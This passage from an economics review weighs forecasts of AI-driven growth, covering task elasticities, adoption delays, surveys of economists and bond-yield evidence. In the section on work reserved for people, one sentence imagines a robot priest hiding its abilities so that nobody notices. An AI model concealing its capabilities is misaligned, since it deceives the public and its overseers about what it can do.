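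The more pressing problem is how fast anyone can build power plants and transmission lines. Abundant desert sunlight doesn't help a data center that needs electricity next year if the solar plants and lines will take longer to build. Epoch's researchers name electricity supply as a constraint that their model doesn't fully capture.

Erdil and Besiroglu tested the effect of such delays with a small model in which money spent today turns into working equipment only gradually. Growth, g, then satisfies

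g · (1 + g·D) = growth without delays

where D is the average delay in years. The table applies this to an economy that would otherwise grow 30% a year.

| Average delay between spending and working equipment | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 2 years | 21% |
| 5 years | 16% |
| 10 years | 13% |

They call the reduction minor, but a two-year delay is enough to bring growth below the explosive threshold. The same formula also provides a good reply to the skeptics, because the average delay would have to be 300 years to bring growth down to 3%. Construction delays can slow explosive growth to very fast growth, but they can't explain ordinary growth by themselves.

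History is only a rough guide. China grew about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% in its best years, so explosive growth would require twice China's best pace. Erdil and Besiroglu also note that growth has sped up roughly thirtyfold since the first farming societies and has met one major obstacle, slow population growth. A simple statistical rule applied to this record gives a 40% chance that a new obstacle appears before growth speeds up another tenfold. Their own estimate is lower, at 10–33%. The rule can't give a very precise answer because it relies on a single past obstacle.

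### Work that laws or customs reserve for people

A government can create a weak link on purpose. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of laws that bar AI from courtrooms or hospitals without adequate human supervision. Governments could also limit the size of training runs or restrict training data. Even without a law, firms may keep people in charge of important decisions if AI remains unreliable.

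Suppose a quarter of all tasks stay with people for such reasons, and tasks are harder to replace than assumed so far, with an elasticity of one-third. Erdil and Besiroglu, who regard both assumptions as pessimistic, calculate that output would still rise eightfold. That would count as explosive growth if it happened within about eight years. But it requires everyone who loses work to move into the protected quarter. If nobody moves, output only doubles. A licensing rule that reserves medicine for doctors also limits how many people can become doctors, so the actual gain could be much closer to a doubling.

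Erdil and Besiroglu expect restrictions to weaken over time. As chips and algorithms improve, training a powerful system gets cheaper, and a government that wants to prevent it has to watch more and more people. This argument is reasonable for limits on training, but it applies much less to rules about who may sign a prescription or sentence a defendant, because courts and hospitals are easy to find and inspect.

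Korinek and Suh suggest another way such protection could end. If AI judges were clearly fairer and more consistent than human ones, the public might no longer accept human judges. A robot priest that understood people better than any human priest might even hide its abilities so that nobody noticed the difference.

As other work becomes cheap, spending shifts toward the scarce tasks, as in Baumol's cost disease, and the people who do them earn more. These workers would then have more to lose from automation and more money to lobby against it, but their customers would have just as strong a reason to want cheaper services. Economists can use models to calculate what a restriction on automation would cost, but not to predict whether workers or customers will prevail.

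### Slow adoption

Even if AI can do a task and the law allows it, a firm may take years to hand the task over. It has to buy equipment, rearrange the work, retrain people and find out which mistakes the system makes. Electricity and computers took decades to spread for similar reasons.

Korinek and Suh include part of this delay in an extension of their model. In the main version, firms can move any machine to any task, so output jumps as soon as AI learns something new. In the extension, each task needs its own kind of capital, such as compute for a language model, and firms don't build that capital until the task becomes automatable. At first, the new tasks have no compute, so people keep doing them at their old wage. As firms add compute, it replaces people and wages fall. Once there is enough compute to do all of the new tasks, wages start to rise again and the unusually high return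 on compute disappears.

In this model, automation can be technically possible for years before it has much effect on output. Korinek and Suh note that the same applies to the knowledge firms build up about using a new technology, which they can't simply buy or move from one task to another.

Adoption could be faster this time. A firm can rent AI over the internet, and AI can help write the software that connects it to the firm's systems. Firms that wait can also lose customers to competitors that adopt it first. But none of this speeds up a hospital's safety review or a factory's next renovation, and mistakes in either place can kill people.

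Slow adoption spreads the gain over more years but doesn't make it smaller. The table shows the growth that AI would add each year.

| Total gain in output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years | Over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 7.2% | 3.5% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 10-fold | 26% | 12% | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| 100-fold | 58% | 26% | 12% | 5.9% |

If AI can only double output, adoption over 40 years produces a boom about as strong as the one that came with computers. If it can raise output a hundredfold, the world economy would grow far faster than it does now even if adoption took 80 years. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect modest growth in the next ten years, but it supports a forecast of modest growth for the whole century only if weak links also keep the total gain small.

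### How well do economists know the elasticity?

Most of these calculations have used an elasticity of 0.5. Korinek and Suh call that value standard in the literature, but economists have hardly measured the elasticity between tasks. They usually borrow estimates of how easily machines can replace workers in the economy as a whole.

Both Epoch papers rely on a review by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, which combined many estimates for the United States and found a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. The whole range is below one, which supports the idea of weak links, but it is wide enough to change the conclusion.

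| Elasticity | Output when half of tasks are free | Output when 90% of tasks are free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, Erdil and Besiroglu's pessimistic case | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.45, low end of the review | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| 0.5, Korinek and Suh | 2 | 10 |
| 0.61, GATE's default | 2.9 | 35 |
| 0.87, high end of the review | 103 | 5 million |

These figures are cautious because they assume that nobody moves. In the bottom row, scarce tasks hardly matter, and the supply of machines would limit output long before they did. In the top two rows, AI that does half of all work for free adds less to the economy than a few decades of ordinary growth.

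The borrowed estimates are probably too high for this purpose. When wages rise, customers can buy more of what machines already make, and firms can use machines for new tasks. Economy-wide studies measure both responses, but the elasticity between tasks should include only the first, because these models count the spread of automation separately. But the estimates also come from periods when no large group of tasks became nearly free, so they provide little evidence of how thoroughly people would reorganize their work if that happened. Epoch's *GATE* allows any value from 0.17 to 0.83.

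The elasticity of substitution is hard to measure directly, even within one industry. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at either 2.6 or about zero for computing power and staff at AI companies. The higher estimate fell to 0.9 when they calculated the price of computing differently, which is too close to one to tell whether computing power and staff replace or complement each other.

Nordhaus found that goods whose prices fell fastest lost only a little of their share of consumer spending, which suggests an elasticity of substitution not far below one. But consumers can substitute one product for another more easily than a firm can substitute one production step for another. A surgeon, for example, can't make up for a missing anesthetist by operating faster.

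A single elasticity of substitution may not be enough, because it changes over time, as Golub pointed out, and an average could hide the tasks that matter most. A few steps that nobody can replace or speed up might hold back an industry in which everything else is easy to substitute.

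## Which premises separate the low and high estimates

Acemoglu expects AI to raise TFP by a total of 0.66% over ten years, while some models in which AI does all work produce growth of 18% a year or more. Changing Acemoglu's premises one at a time shows which ones account for the gap. These calculations are illustrations, not forecasts.

### Larger numbers in the same formula

Acemoglu got his estimate by multiplying the share of work exposed to AI, the fraction of that work worth automating, the labor saved, and labor's share of the cost. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with different numbers. The first five rows of the table lead from his estimate to theirs, and the last two go beyond theirs.

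| Inputs | TFP gain over ten years | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| AI can help with 60% of work, not 20% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Also, half of that is worth automating, not 23% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Also, AI saves 40% of the labor, not 27% | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| Also, labor is 57% of the cost, not 53.5% | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| 60% of work, all worth automating, half the labor saved, labor's share as in the first row | 16% | 1.5% |
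| All work, all worth automating, all the labor saved | 54% | 4.4% |

The exposed share makes the largest difference and is the least certain. Aghion and Bunel took the 60% from a study of the abilities that jobs require. Two studies that looked at tasks rather than abilities put the share just below 20%.

The change to the second input has better support, because the 23% reflects 2023 costs. Svanberg and colleagues projected that if costs fall 22% a year, about the recent pace for computing, half of the exposed tasks would become worth automating within a decade.

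Aghion and Bunel estimated the labor saved by averaging three experiments, including one in which programmers worked 56% faster. Acemoglu had left that one out because its task was so narrow. The sixth row assumes that AI could save half the labor in 60% of the economy, which no experiment comes close to showing.

*Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects the gains separately for 65 American industries and estimates that AI will add at most 0.9 percentage points to annual TFP growth. This is close to Aghion and Bunel's central estimate.

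The last row shows the largest gain the formula allows, because firms would still have to pay for buildings and equipment even if AI did all the work for free. An exact calculation that accounts for the size of the change gives 8% a year instead of 4.4%, but only for one decade. Larger inputs to the formula can therefore turn a negligible gain into a boom, but they can't produce explosive growth.

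### More tasks each year

Acemoglu assumes a fixed list of tasks that AI can help with. If the list grew at a steady rate instead, growth would last longer but would not be faster. For example, if AI learned to help with another 6% of all tasks every year and saved half the labor on each, it would help with 60% of tasks after ten years, and TFP would be 16% higher, as in the sixth row. After 17 years it would help with every task, TFP would be 27% higher, and the gains would stop.

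Growth is much faster if AI does the same 60% of tasks without human help and in unlimited amounts. By the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.5, output then rises more than sixfold if everyone moves to the remaining tasks. Over ten years, that is growth of 20% a year.

There is strong evidence that AI's abilities are growing, but much less that AI can finish ordinary work alone. Epoch AI tested six models in November, and none met its standard for employees.

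### More AI workers each year

AI can do unlimited work only if computers can run an enormous number of AI workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* estimates that the world's computers could have run at most 100 million in 2023, about 3% of the human workforce. If that number never grew, AI that could do every task would raise output by only about 3%. One AI worker for every human worker would produce a one-time doubling of output.

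In the Y = AK model, the premise that firms can buy labor in the form of AI workers makes explosive growth possible, and the price of an AI worker determines whether it happens. Firms have to keep adding AI workers for growth to continue, so growth is ordinary if each one costs $130,000 and explosive if each one costs $15,000. Nobody can measure that price yet, because no AI system can do every job.

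Erdil and Besiroglu also consider whether limited demand could slow growth. When the human population doubles, the number of customers doubles too, and each can keep buying the same things. AI workers add to production without adding customers, so each person has to consume more. If people soon have enough of existing products, growth requires better ones, which may be harder to create than more of the same. They respond that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology. A long boom would therefore still be possible, provided that land and other resources don't run short.

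### AI that also does research

The last premise to change is who does the research. In Bloom and colleagues' estimates, doubling research effort eventually raises American TFP by about 25%. If AI does all research and research spending grows along with the capital stock, each doubling of capital makes all capital 25% more productive, so growth speeds up. The table assumes that discoveries come into use at once and that AI workers don't get cheaper for any other reason.

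| Price of an AI worker | Growth without AI research | Time until AI research raises growth to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $130,000 | 3.3% a year | 45 years |
| $50,000 | 11% a year | 11 years |
| $15,000 | 33% a year | Already above 30% |

Research makes growth accelerate, but the price of AI workers determines how soon it becomes explosive. Real discoveries take time to come into use, so explosive growth would arrive later. The 25% is also an uncertain guide, because it comes from decades when people did the research and research effort grew far more slowly than it would with AI workers.

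A more cautious way to include research is to add a fixed amount to growth. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, describes one such estimate, made by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in 2023. They assumed that AI would make mental work 30% more productive over ten years. Since such work is about 60% of the economy, output would rise by 18%. They then added one percentage point a year for faster innovation. After 20 years, output would have nearly doubled, whereas without AI it would have grown by 33%. The extra point is a guess, and because it stays constant, growth never accelerates.

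### The premises side by side

The table compares five of the best-known calculations.

| Premise | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and Suh, AGI in 20 years | Erdil and Besiroglu | *GATE*, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI being modeled | AI with the abilities and costs of about 2023 | Similar abilities, falling costs | AGI | AI that can replace workers in most or all tasks | AI that improves with compute |
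| Time horizon | 10 years | 10 years | 20 years to AGI, then the long run | This century | From 2025, with no end date |
| Final share of tasks | 4.6% | 30% | 100% | 100%, or 90% in one argument | 100% |
| Elasticity between tasks | Not needed | Not needed | 0.5 | 0.5 in the example with 90% | 0.61 |
| Can investment produce labor? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research feedback | None | None | Only in an extension | In one of three arguments | Only for chips and AI software |
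| Frictions | People keep tasks that are unprofitable to automate | The same | None in the main version | Nine objections, each with a probability | Extra costs of expanding quickly |
| Result | 0.07 points of TFP growth a year | 0.7 points of TFP growth a year | 18% growth a year | 33–66% chance of widespread automation and then 30% growth this century | 23% growth in 2027 |

The low and high estimates differ most clearly in whether they assume that investment can produce labor. All three models with very high growth assume this, and neither of the low estimates does. The elasticity does not explain the gap. It is well below one in both GATE and Korinek and Suh's model, so both have weak links, but they still produce very fast growth.

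These results depend less on research feedback than they might seem to. Korinek and Suh get 18% growth without it, and GATE includes it only for AI itself.

### Today's AI or tomorrow's

These premises differ because economists disagree about method. Acemoglu based his estimate on AI that researchers had already tested. Anyone can check where each of his numbers comes from, but the estimate applies to the next decade only if AI changes little. Economists who extrapolate AI's progress don't need that assumption, but they have to guess how long the trends will last and how they will affect ordinary work.

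One response is to keep the tested numbers but forecast over a shorter period. Cunningham reports that economists at the International Monetary Fund applied almost the same inputs as Acemoglu to Europe, but over five years instead of ten, because the method does not capture long-term transformation. They estimated a total productivity gain of about 1%. The shorter period is sensible because estimates based on current AI become less reliable with every new model.

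The models with the highest growth estimates are also the most sensitive to errors in extrapolating trends. If the cost of using AI falls 22% a year, it drops to 8% of its starting level in ten years, compared with 0.1% if it falls 50% a year. In Acemoglu's formula, the faster decline raises the share of tasks worth automating only from about 50% to 80%. In a model where firms can buy AI workers, a much smaller difference in price can determine whether growth is ordinary or explosive.

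Aghion and Bunel also avoided both problems by looking at earlier technologies. In Europe, productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 3.1% a year when electricity spread through industry in the 1920s. In the United States, it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% during the digital boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI has a similar effect, it will raise annual productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points.

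The gains from electricity took about thirty years to appear. Early factories drove all their machines from one central shaft, and productivity rose only after each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory floor. Comparing AI with earlier technologies such as electricity is useful for judging how long firms take to reorganize. The comparison is a weaker measure of AI's total effect, because it attributes the whole increase in growth to one technology and includes only technologies that succeeded. It also can't show what happens when machines replace workers everywhere, because neither electricity nor computers did that.

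### Forecasts and scenarios

Cunningham's table of estimates of extra growth from AI runs from 0.07% for Acemoglu to 18% for Korinek and Suh and 30% for GATE, but it mixes different kinds of numbers. Acemoglu's is a forecast for a particular decade, while Korinek and Suh's is the total growth rate in one of four scenarios, to which they assign no probability.

GATE's 30% figure most clearly shows the problem with treating a model's output as its author's forecast. Some reasonable settings produce American growth averaging 30% over the next ten years, but Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he does not expect this. He expects such growth to take longer and thinks the model itself might be wrong.

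Conditional results are still useful because they show what someone who accepts certain premises should also expect. A person who thinks that AI will do nearly all work by 2045, at a low price, needs a specific reason to predict 2% growth. But a scenario can't establish its own premises, so to turn it into a forecast, an economist has to estimate the probability that AGI arrives and the probability that nothing else prevents fast growth. Erdil and Besiroglu did this with their estimate of 33–66%, and they warned that the estimate extends growth models beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them.

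### Ten thousand years of growth

Economists can use historical growth rates, rather than a model of AI, to judge whether explosive growth is plausible. World output probably took thousands of years to double in early human history, but it doubled between 2000 and 2019. If growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, further acceleration would continue a very old pattern.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, tested this idea on estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In simplified form, his model is

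growth of Y = s·Y^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output, s sets the scale, δ covers steady gains and losses from outside the model, and B measures how strongly the size of the economy speeds up growth. If B is zero, size has no effect. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes about a third less time. After a doubling that took 19 years, the next ones would take 13, 9 and 6 years, and infinitely many would fit into about 41 years. Roodman's full model reaches infinity even sooner, in a median year of 2047.

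Roodman does not think output can become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. Output might increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse if growth destroys something the economy needs, such as natural resources.

Similar curves have failed before. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted one to world population that became infinite on November 13, 2026, but population growth had slowed to about 1% a year by 2019. Roodman's curve also fits recent economic growth badly. Without the random shocks, an explosion in 2047 would imply growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but the average since 2000 was 3.7%.

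*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* offers an explanation for why growth has stopped accelerating. When ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires a growing population. For most of history, more output could feed more people, who then had more ideas. In modern times, richer societies have had fewer children, which broke that link. AI workers could restore it, because a richer economy can buy more of them. The argument from history therefore depends on the same premise as the growth models, that investment can produce labor.

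In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel questioned Michael Kremer's well-known 1993 claim that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy. Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel concluded that a single jump in growth around the time of the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as thousands of years of acceleration.

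One commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* agreed that the data for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too poor to use. But growth also accelerated after 1500, where the data are much better. The commenter also argued that a theory of separate jumps needs more adjustable parameters to fit the same history. Another commenter pointed out that the growth rate doesn't have to rise in proportion to output for output to reach infinity. Any exponent B above zero is enough if the trend continues.

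Garfinkel's criticism of the data is convincing, and it makes precise estimates such as 0.55 hard to trust. It is weaker evidence against another acceleration. Hanson also described history as a series of separate growth periods, and projected that the economy would double within days in the next one. The Industrial Revolution alone shows that growth can rise far above any earlier rate. That weakens the objection that 30% growth is unprecedented, but it does not show that AI will cause such growth or when.

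Economists also disagree about what caused past growth. Erdil and Besiroglu favor semi-endogenous theory, which can explain both why growth accelerated and why it later stopped accelerating. They concede that other economists, including Acemoglu, give more weight to institutions, such as property rights and forms of government. If institutions matter most, a much larger workforce might raise growth less than their model predicts.

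### Where the economists contradict each other

Acemoglu's estimate contradicts Aghion and Bunel's, because they apply the same formula to the same decade and get answers that differ by a factor of ten. Acemoglu's estimate is probably too low even within his own framework. Raising the exposed share to Arnon's 40% and the share worth automating to 50%, with his other inputs unchanged, gives a gain of 2.9% over ten years. This is more than four times his figure, but still only about 0.3% a year.

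Acemoglu mostly answers a different question from Erdil and Besiroglu. He estimates how much AI will add to total factor productivity (TFP) within ten years if it affects about 5% of work, while they consider what would happen to growth this century if AI could do nearly all work. TFP could rise by less than 1% over the ten years he considers, and growth could still become explosive in the 2050s.

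Economists disagree about how likely AGI is to arrive soon. Acemoglu has said that he would reconsider if AI could automate about 40% of a typical worker's tasks. But even if all of those tasks were worth automating, his formula and his other inputs would give a gain of only 5.8% over ten years. An economist could therefore accept very rapid progress in AI and still forecast slow growth if they kept using a formula in which the workforce can't grow.

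## What economists now forecast and what the data show

Economists' questions about AI have changed more than their forecasts. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a large network of American academic economists, held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017. In September 2025, Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek organized NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025* at Stanford, on AI that could remake the whole economy. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists nine "Grand Challenges" for economists, including growth, innovation and income distribution, but also safety risks, the flow of information and who makes decisions.

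In July 2026 they and Tom Cunningham of METR published a short statement. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. It warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and that this could transform the economy more, and much faster, than the Industrial Revolution did.

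Acemoglu signed too, a month after repeating his forecast of small productivity gains. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *'We are driving in the fog'* that recent advances had made Acemoglu more worried about near-term disruption. His signature doesn't contradict his forecast, because the statement describes what *may* happen. The signatures show that leading economists now consider a transformation possible, but not how likely they think it is.

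### What economists expect

The Clark Center, which polls panels of prominent economists, asked whether AI would lead to "a substantial increase" in the growth of income per person over the next ten years. In the American panel, 46% agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. The European results were almost the same. The question doesn't define "substantial", so someone who expects an extra half a percentage point a year could give the same answer as someone who expects an extra ten points.

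In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants gave numerical forecasts for the American economy, first without any assumption about AI, and then assuming that AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid.

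In the rapid scenario, which is close to AGI, AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%.

| Group | Growth in 2025–2029 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Growth in 2045–2049 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
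|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

These are median forecasts of annual GDP growth. Without an assumption about AI, every group expects growth close to the recent 2.4%. Even if AI progresses rapidly, the economists forecast growth below the 4.1% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. In that scenario, they expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62.6% in early 2025. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the decline, about 10 million jobs, to AI.

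Under the weak-link formula, these forecasts imply little automation. At the growth rates economists expect with rapid AI progress, output in 2050 would be about 50% higher than if it grew 1.7% a year, the typical official long-run forecast. With an elasticity of 0.5, AI would produce that gain by making about a third of all tasks free if the displaced workers did no other work, or about a fifth if they all moved to other tasks. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, so economists seem to expect that firms will still be using only part of what AI can do twenty years later.

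Their written explanations support this reading. They most often mentioned slow adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned aging, trade wars, lower immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centers.

Karger and colleagues found that experts' forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ mostly because experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham had argued that people disagree mainly about whether transformative AI will arrive. If Karger and colleagues are right, more capable models won't by themselves make the forecasts converge.

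The survey is much better evidence about typical expectations than about extreme ones. Economists' forecasts for growth in the late 2040s under rapid AI progress ranged from 1% to 7%, and some AI experts' forecasts were far above 10%. But Karger and colleagues cut off growth at 10% when they combined the participants' ranges, so their results don't show how much probability anyone gives to growth of 30%. Participating economists were also younger and more often European than those invited, though correcting for this hardly changed the results.

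The probabilities for AI progress may already be out of date, because participants gave them before AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. Progress on paid work has been slower. Even in the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, but Claude Fable 5 matched professionals on only 16% of the varied freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

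Forecasts about jobs are just as divided. A month before the 200 economists and researchers issued their statement, The Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

### Budget offices and central banks

Official forecasters expect even less growth than the economists in the survey. Karger and colleagues collected nine other growth forecasts for 2025–2029, from bodies such as the Federal Reserve, the International Monetary Fund and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Eight of these were between 1.9% and 2.1% a year, and the ninth, from the White House's budget office, was 2.8%. The CBO expects TFP to grow about 0.8% a year in this period, while the surveyed economists expect 1.2%.

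A gap of 0.4 points matters a great deal to a government in debt. In the CBO's projection, federal debt grows from 100% of GDP to 172% by 2055. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculate that debt would reach only about 124% if annual productivity growth were half a point higher. Faster growth lowers the ratio because tax revenue rises with incomes, while much of government spending depends on how many people are old or ill. A budget office therefore has good reason to model several AI scenarios, even if it considers AGI remote.

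Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) think large and lasting productivity gains are likely and expect most of the labor market change to come later. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, covers only effects that economists can already measure.

The policy debate is about a productivity boom of fairly ordinary size. Kevin Warsh, Federal Reserve chair since 2026, has argued that AI will raise productivity enough to make room for lower interest rates. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook* cites a Financial Times poll in which leading academics rejected this argument. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog, reports that demand from AI companies has already raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs, and that the costs are reaching buyers of consumer electronics.

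### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Warsh's argument also conflicts with a standard theory, in which people who expect to be much richer want to borrow against their future income. If everyone tries to borrow and nobody wants to save, interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. In the simplest version,

r = ρ + p + η·g − allowance for uncertainty

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. The yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is p. It raises interest rates too, because saving is pointless for people who won't be alive to spend the money. Uncertainty works in the other direction, since people who fear a bad outcome save more. With η at 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10%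 would raise the real rate by 16 percentage points.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this theory to test whether investors believed in AGI. Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong. They turned the idea into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). A later version shows that countries where people expect faster growth tend to have higher real rates.

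The test is less sensitive to a mere possibility of AGI. Suppose investors think there is some chance that, within 30 years, AI will make everyone so rich that money hardly matters, or will kill them. A bond that pays out in 30 years would be worth nothing to them in either case and its usual value otherwise. The table shows how much higher the bond's yearly return would have to be to make up for that chance.

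| Chance that the payment will be worthless to its owner | Extra yearly return on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 33% | 1.4 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 90% | 7.7 percentage points |

Low long-term rates are therefore strong evidence that investors did not consider either outcome nearly certain. They are much weaker evidence against a one-in-three chance, because ordinary changes in saving or government borrowing could offset an effect of 1.4 points.

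Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", whereas the theory that transformative AI would raise rates treats growth as more of the same consumption. People who expected AI to produce an expensive treatment for aging, for example, would have a reason to save now, which would lower interest rates.

### What bond investors did

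Long-term US interest rates have fallen around major AI model releases, whereas simple growth optimism would predict a rise. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied yields on US government bonds, the yearly returns that buyers earn. The July 2026 version covers 30 days between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The fall in long-term yields averaged more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks.

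Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. They counted a release as good news about AI progress if the predicted arrival of general AI moved closer around that time. Yields fell mainly around those releases. The pattern held when they left out up to three releases and when they allowed for other economic news.

In the simplest model, a typical AI release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. An earlier version by Andrews and Farboodi used this interpretation, but it is hard to believe for all 30 releases, because together they would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 points, most of a rich economy's normal growth. In the same model, each release could instead have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited wealth, by about 0.1 percentage points,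 but it would be odd for good news about AI progress to do that 30 times.

The later version leaves the cause open and offers other explanations. AI might enrich stockholders while the households that buy safe bonds expect to lose. Or its gains might go to wealthy people who save much of their income and so bid up the price of bonds. Kung and Paron propose that faster growth improves public finances, which makes government bonds safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would lower yields by about 0.7 points. If so, the 0.066-point fall they cite for the three days around a release would reflect a rise in expected growth of only about 0.01 points.

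In the follow-up study *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi report that bond yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Perhaps investors care about who will collect the gains as well as how large they will be. Bond prices are good evidence that investors respond to AI, but they don't support any particular forecast of growth.

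### An investment boom with little productivity growth

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimated that American spending on data centers and their equipment had reached about 2.5% of GDP. To see how much this spending had changed the economy, he ran the Federal Reserve's main forecasting model with and without the portion above its earlier trend.

That extra spending came to 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of it went to imports. When an American firm buys a chip made abroad, the purchase adds to investment and the import subtracts the same amount, so American GDP doesn't change. The data centers had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Rising stock prices also led people to spend more, which brought the total to 0.6%. The effect on the world economy, which is what GATE models, is larger because the imported chips count as output in the countries that make them.

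Some of the AI investment may also have displaced other investment. Excluding data centers, computers and communications equipment, private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Brainard (2025) describes how AI companies need so much capital that borrowing becomes more expensive for everyone else. In the models where an economy grows by adding AI workers, total investment has to rise, and money that AI companies draw away from factories and offices doesn't raise the total.

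Furman's simulation covers only spending and leaves out any effect of AI on productivity. He thought he could see the first signs of such an effect but called them "debatable and not large". In July he had told the Chinese business news service Yicai (Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*) that American labor productivity had grown 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. He guessed that AI had contributed about half a percentage point in total over that period. He expected labor productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

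Other economists read the same statistics differently. In February, Brynjolfsson saw the start of a lasting rise after productivity growth doubled in 2025 (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Feng that the growth of 2024 and 2025 had not come from TFP, and that TFP had fallen in 2026. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI could have caused it. Their conclusion fits the timing best, since most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

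### Young workers

Economists have found larger effects among people at the start of their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the others. Their employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. The paper finds no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

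Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where AI mainly assists people. Employment of young workers also fell in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced workers grew in jobs that rely on practice.

Critics offer other explanations for the gap, such as higher interest rates, remote work and overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they compare people with similar education, part of it began before generative AI was widespread, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't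 claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

The strongest reason to doubt that AI is the main cause is a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which Karger and colleagues cite. It found similar declines among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were the main cause, the firms that use it should have cut back most.

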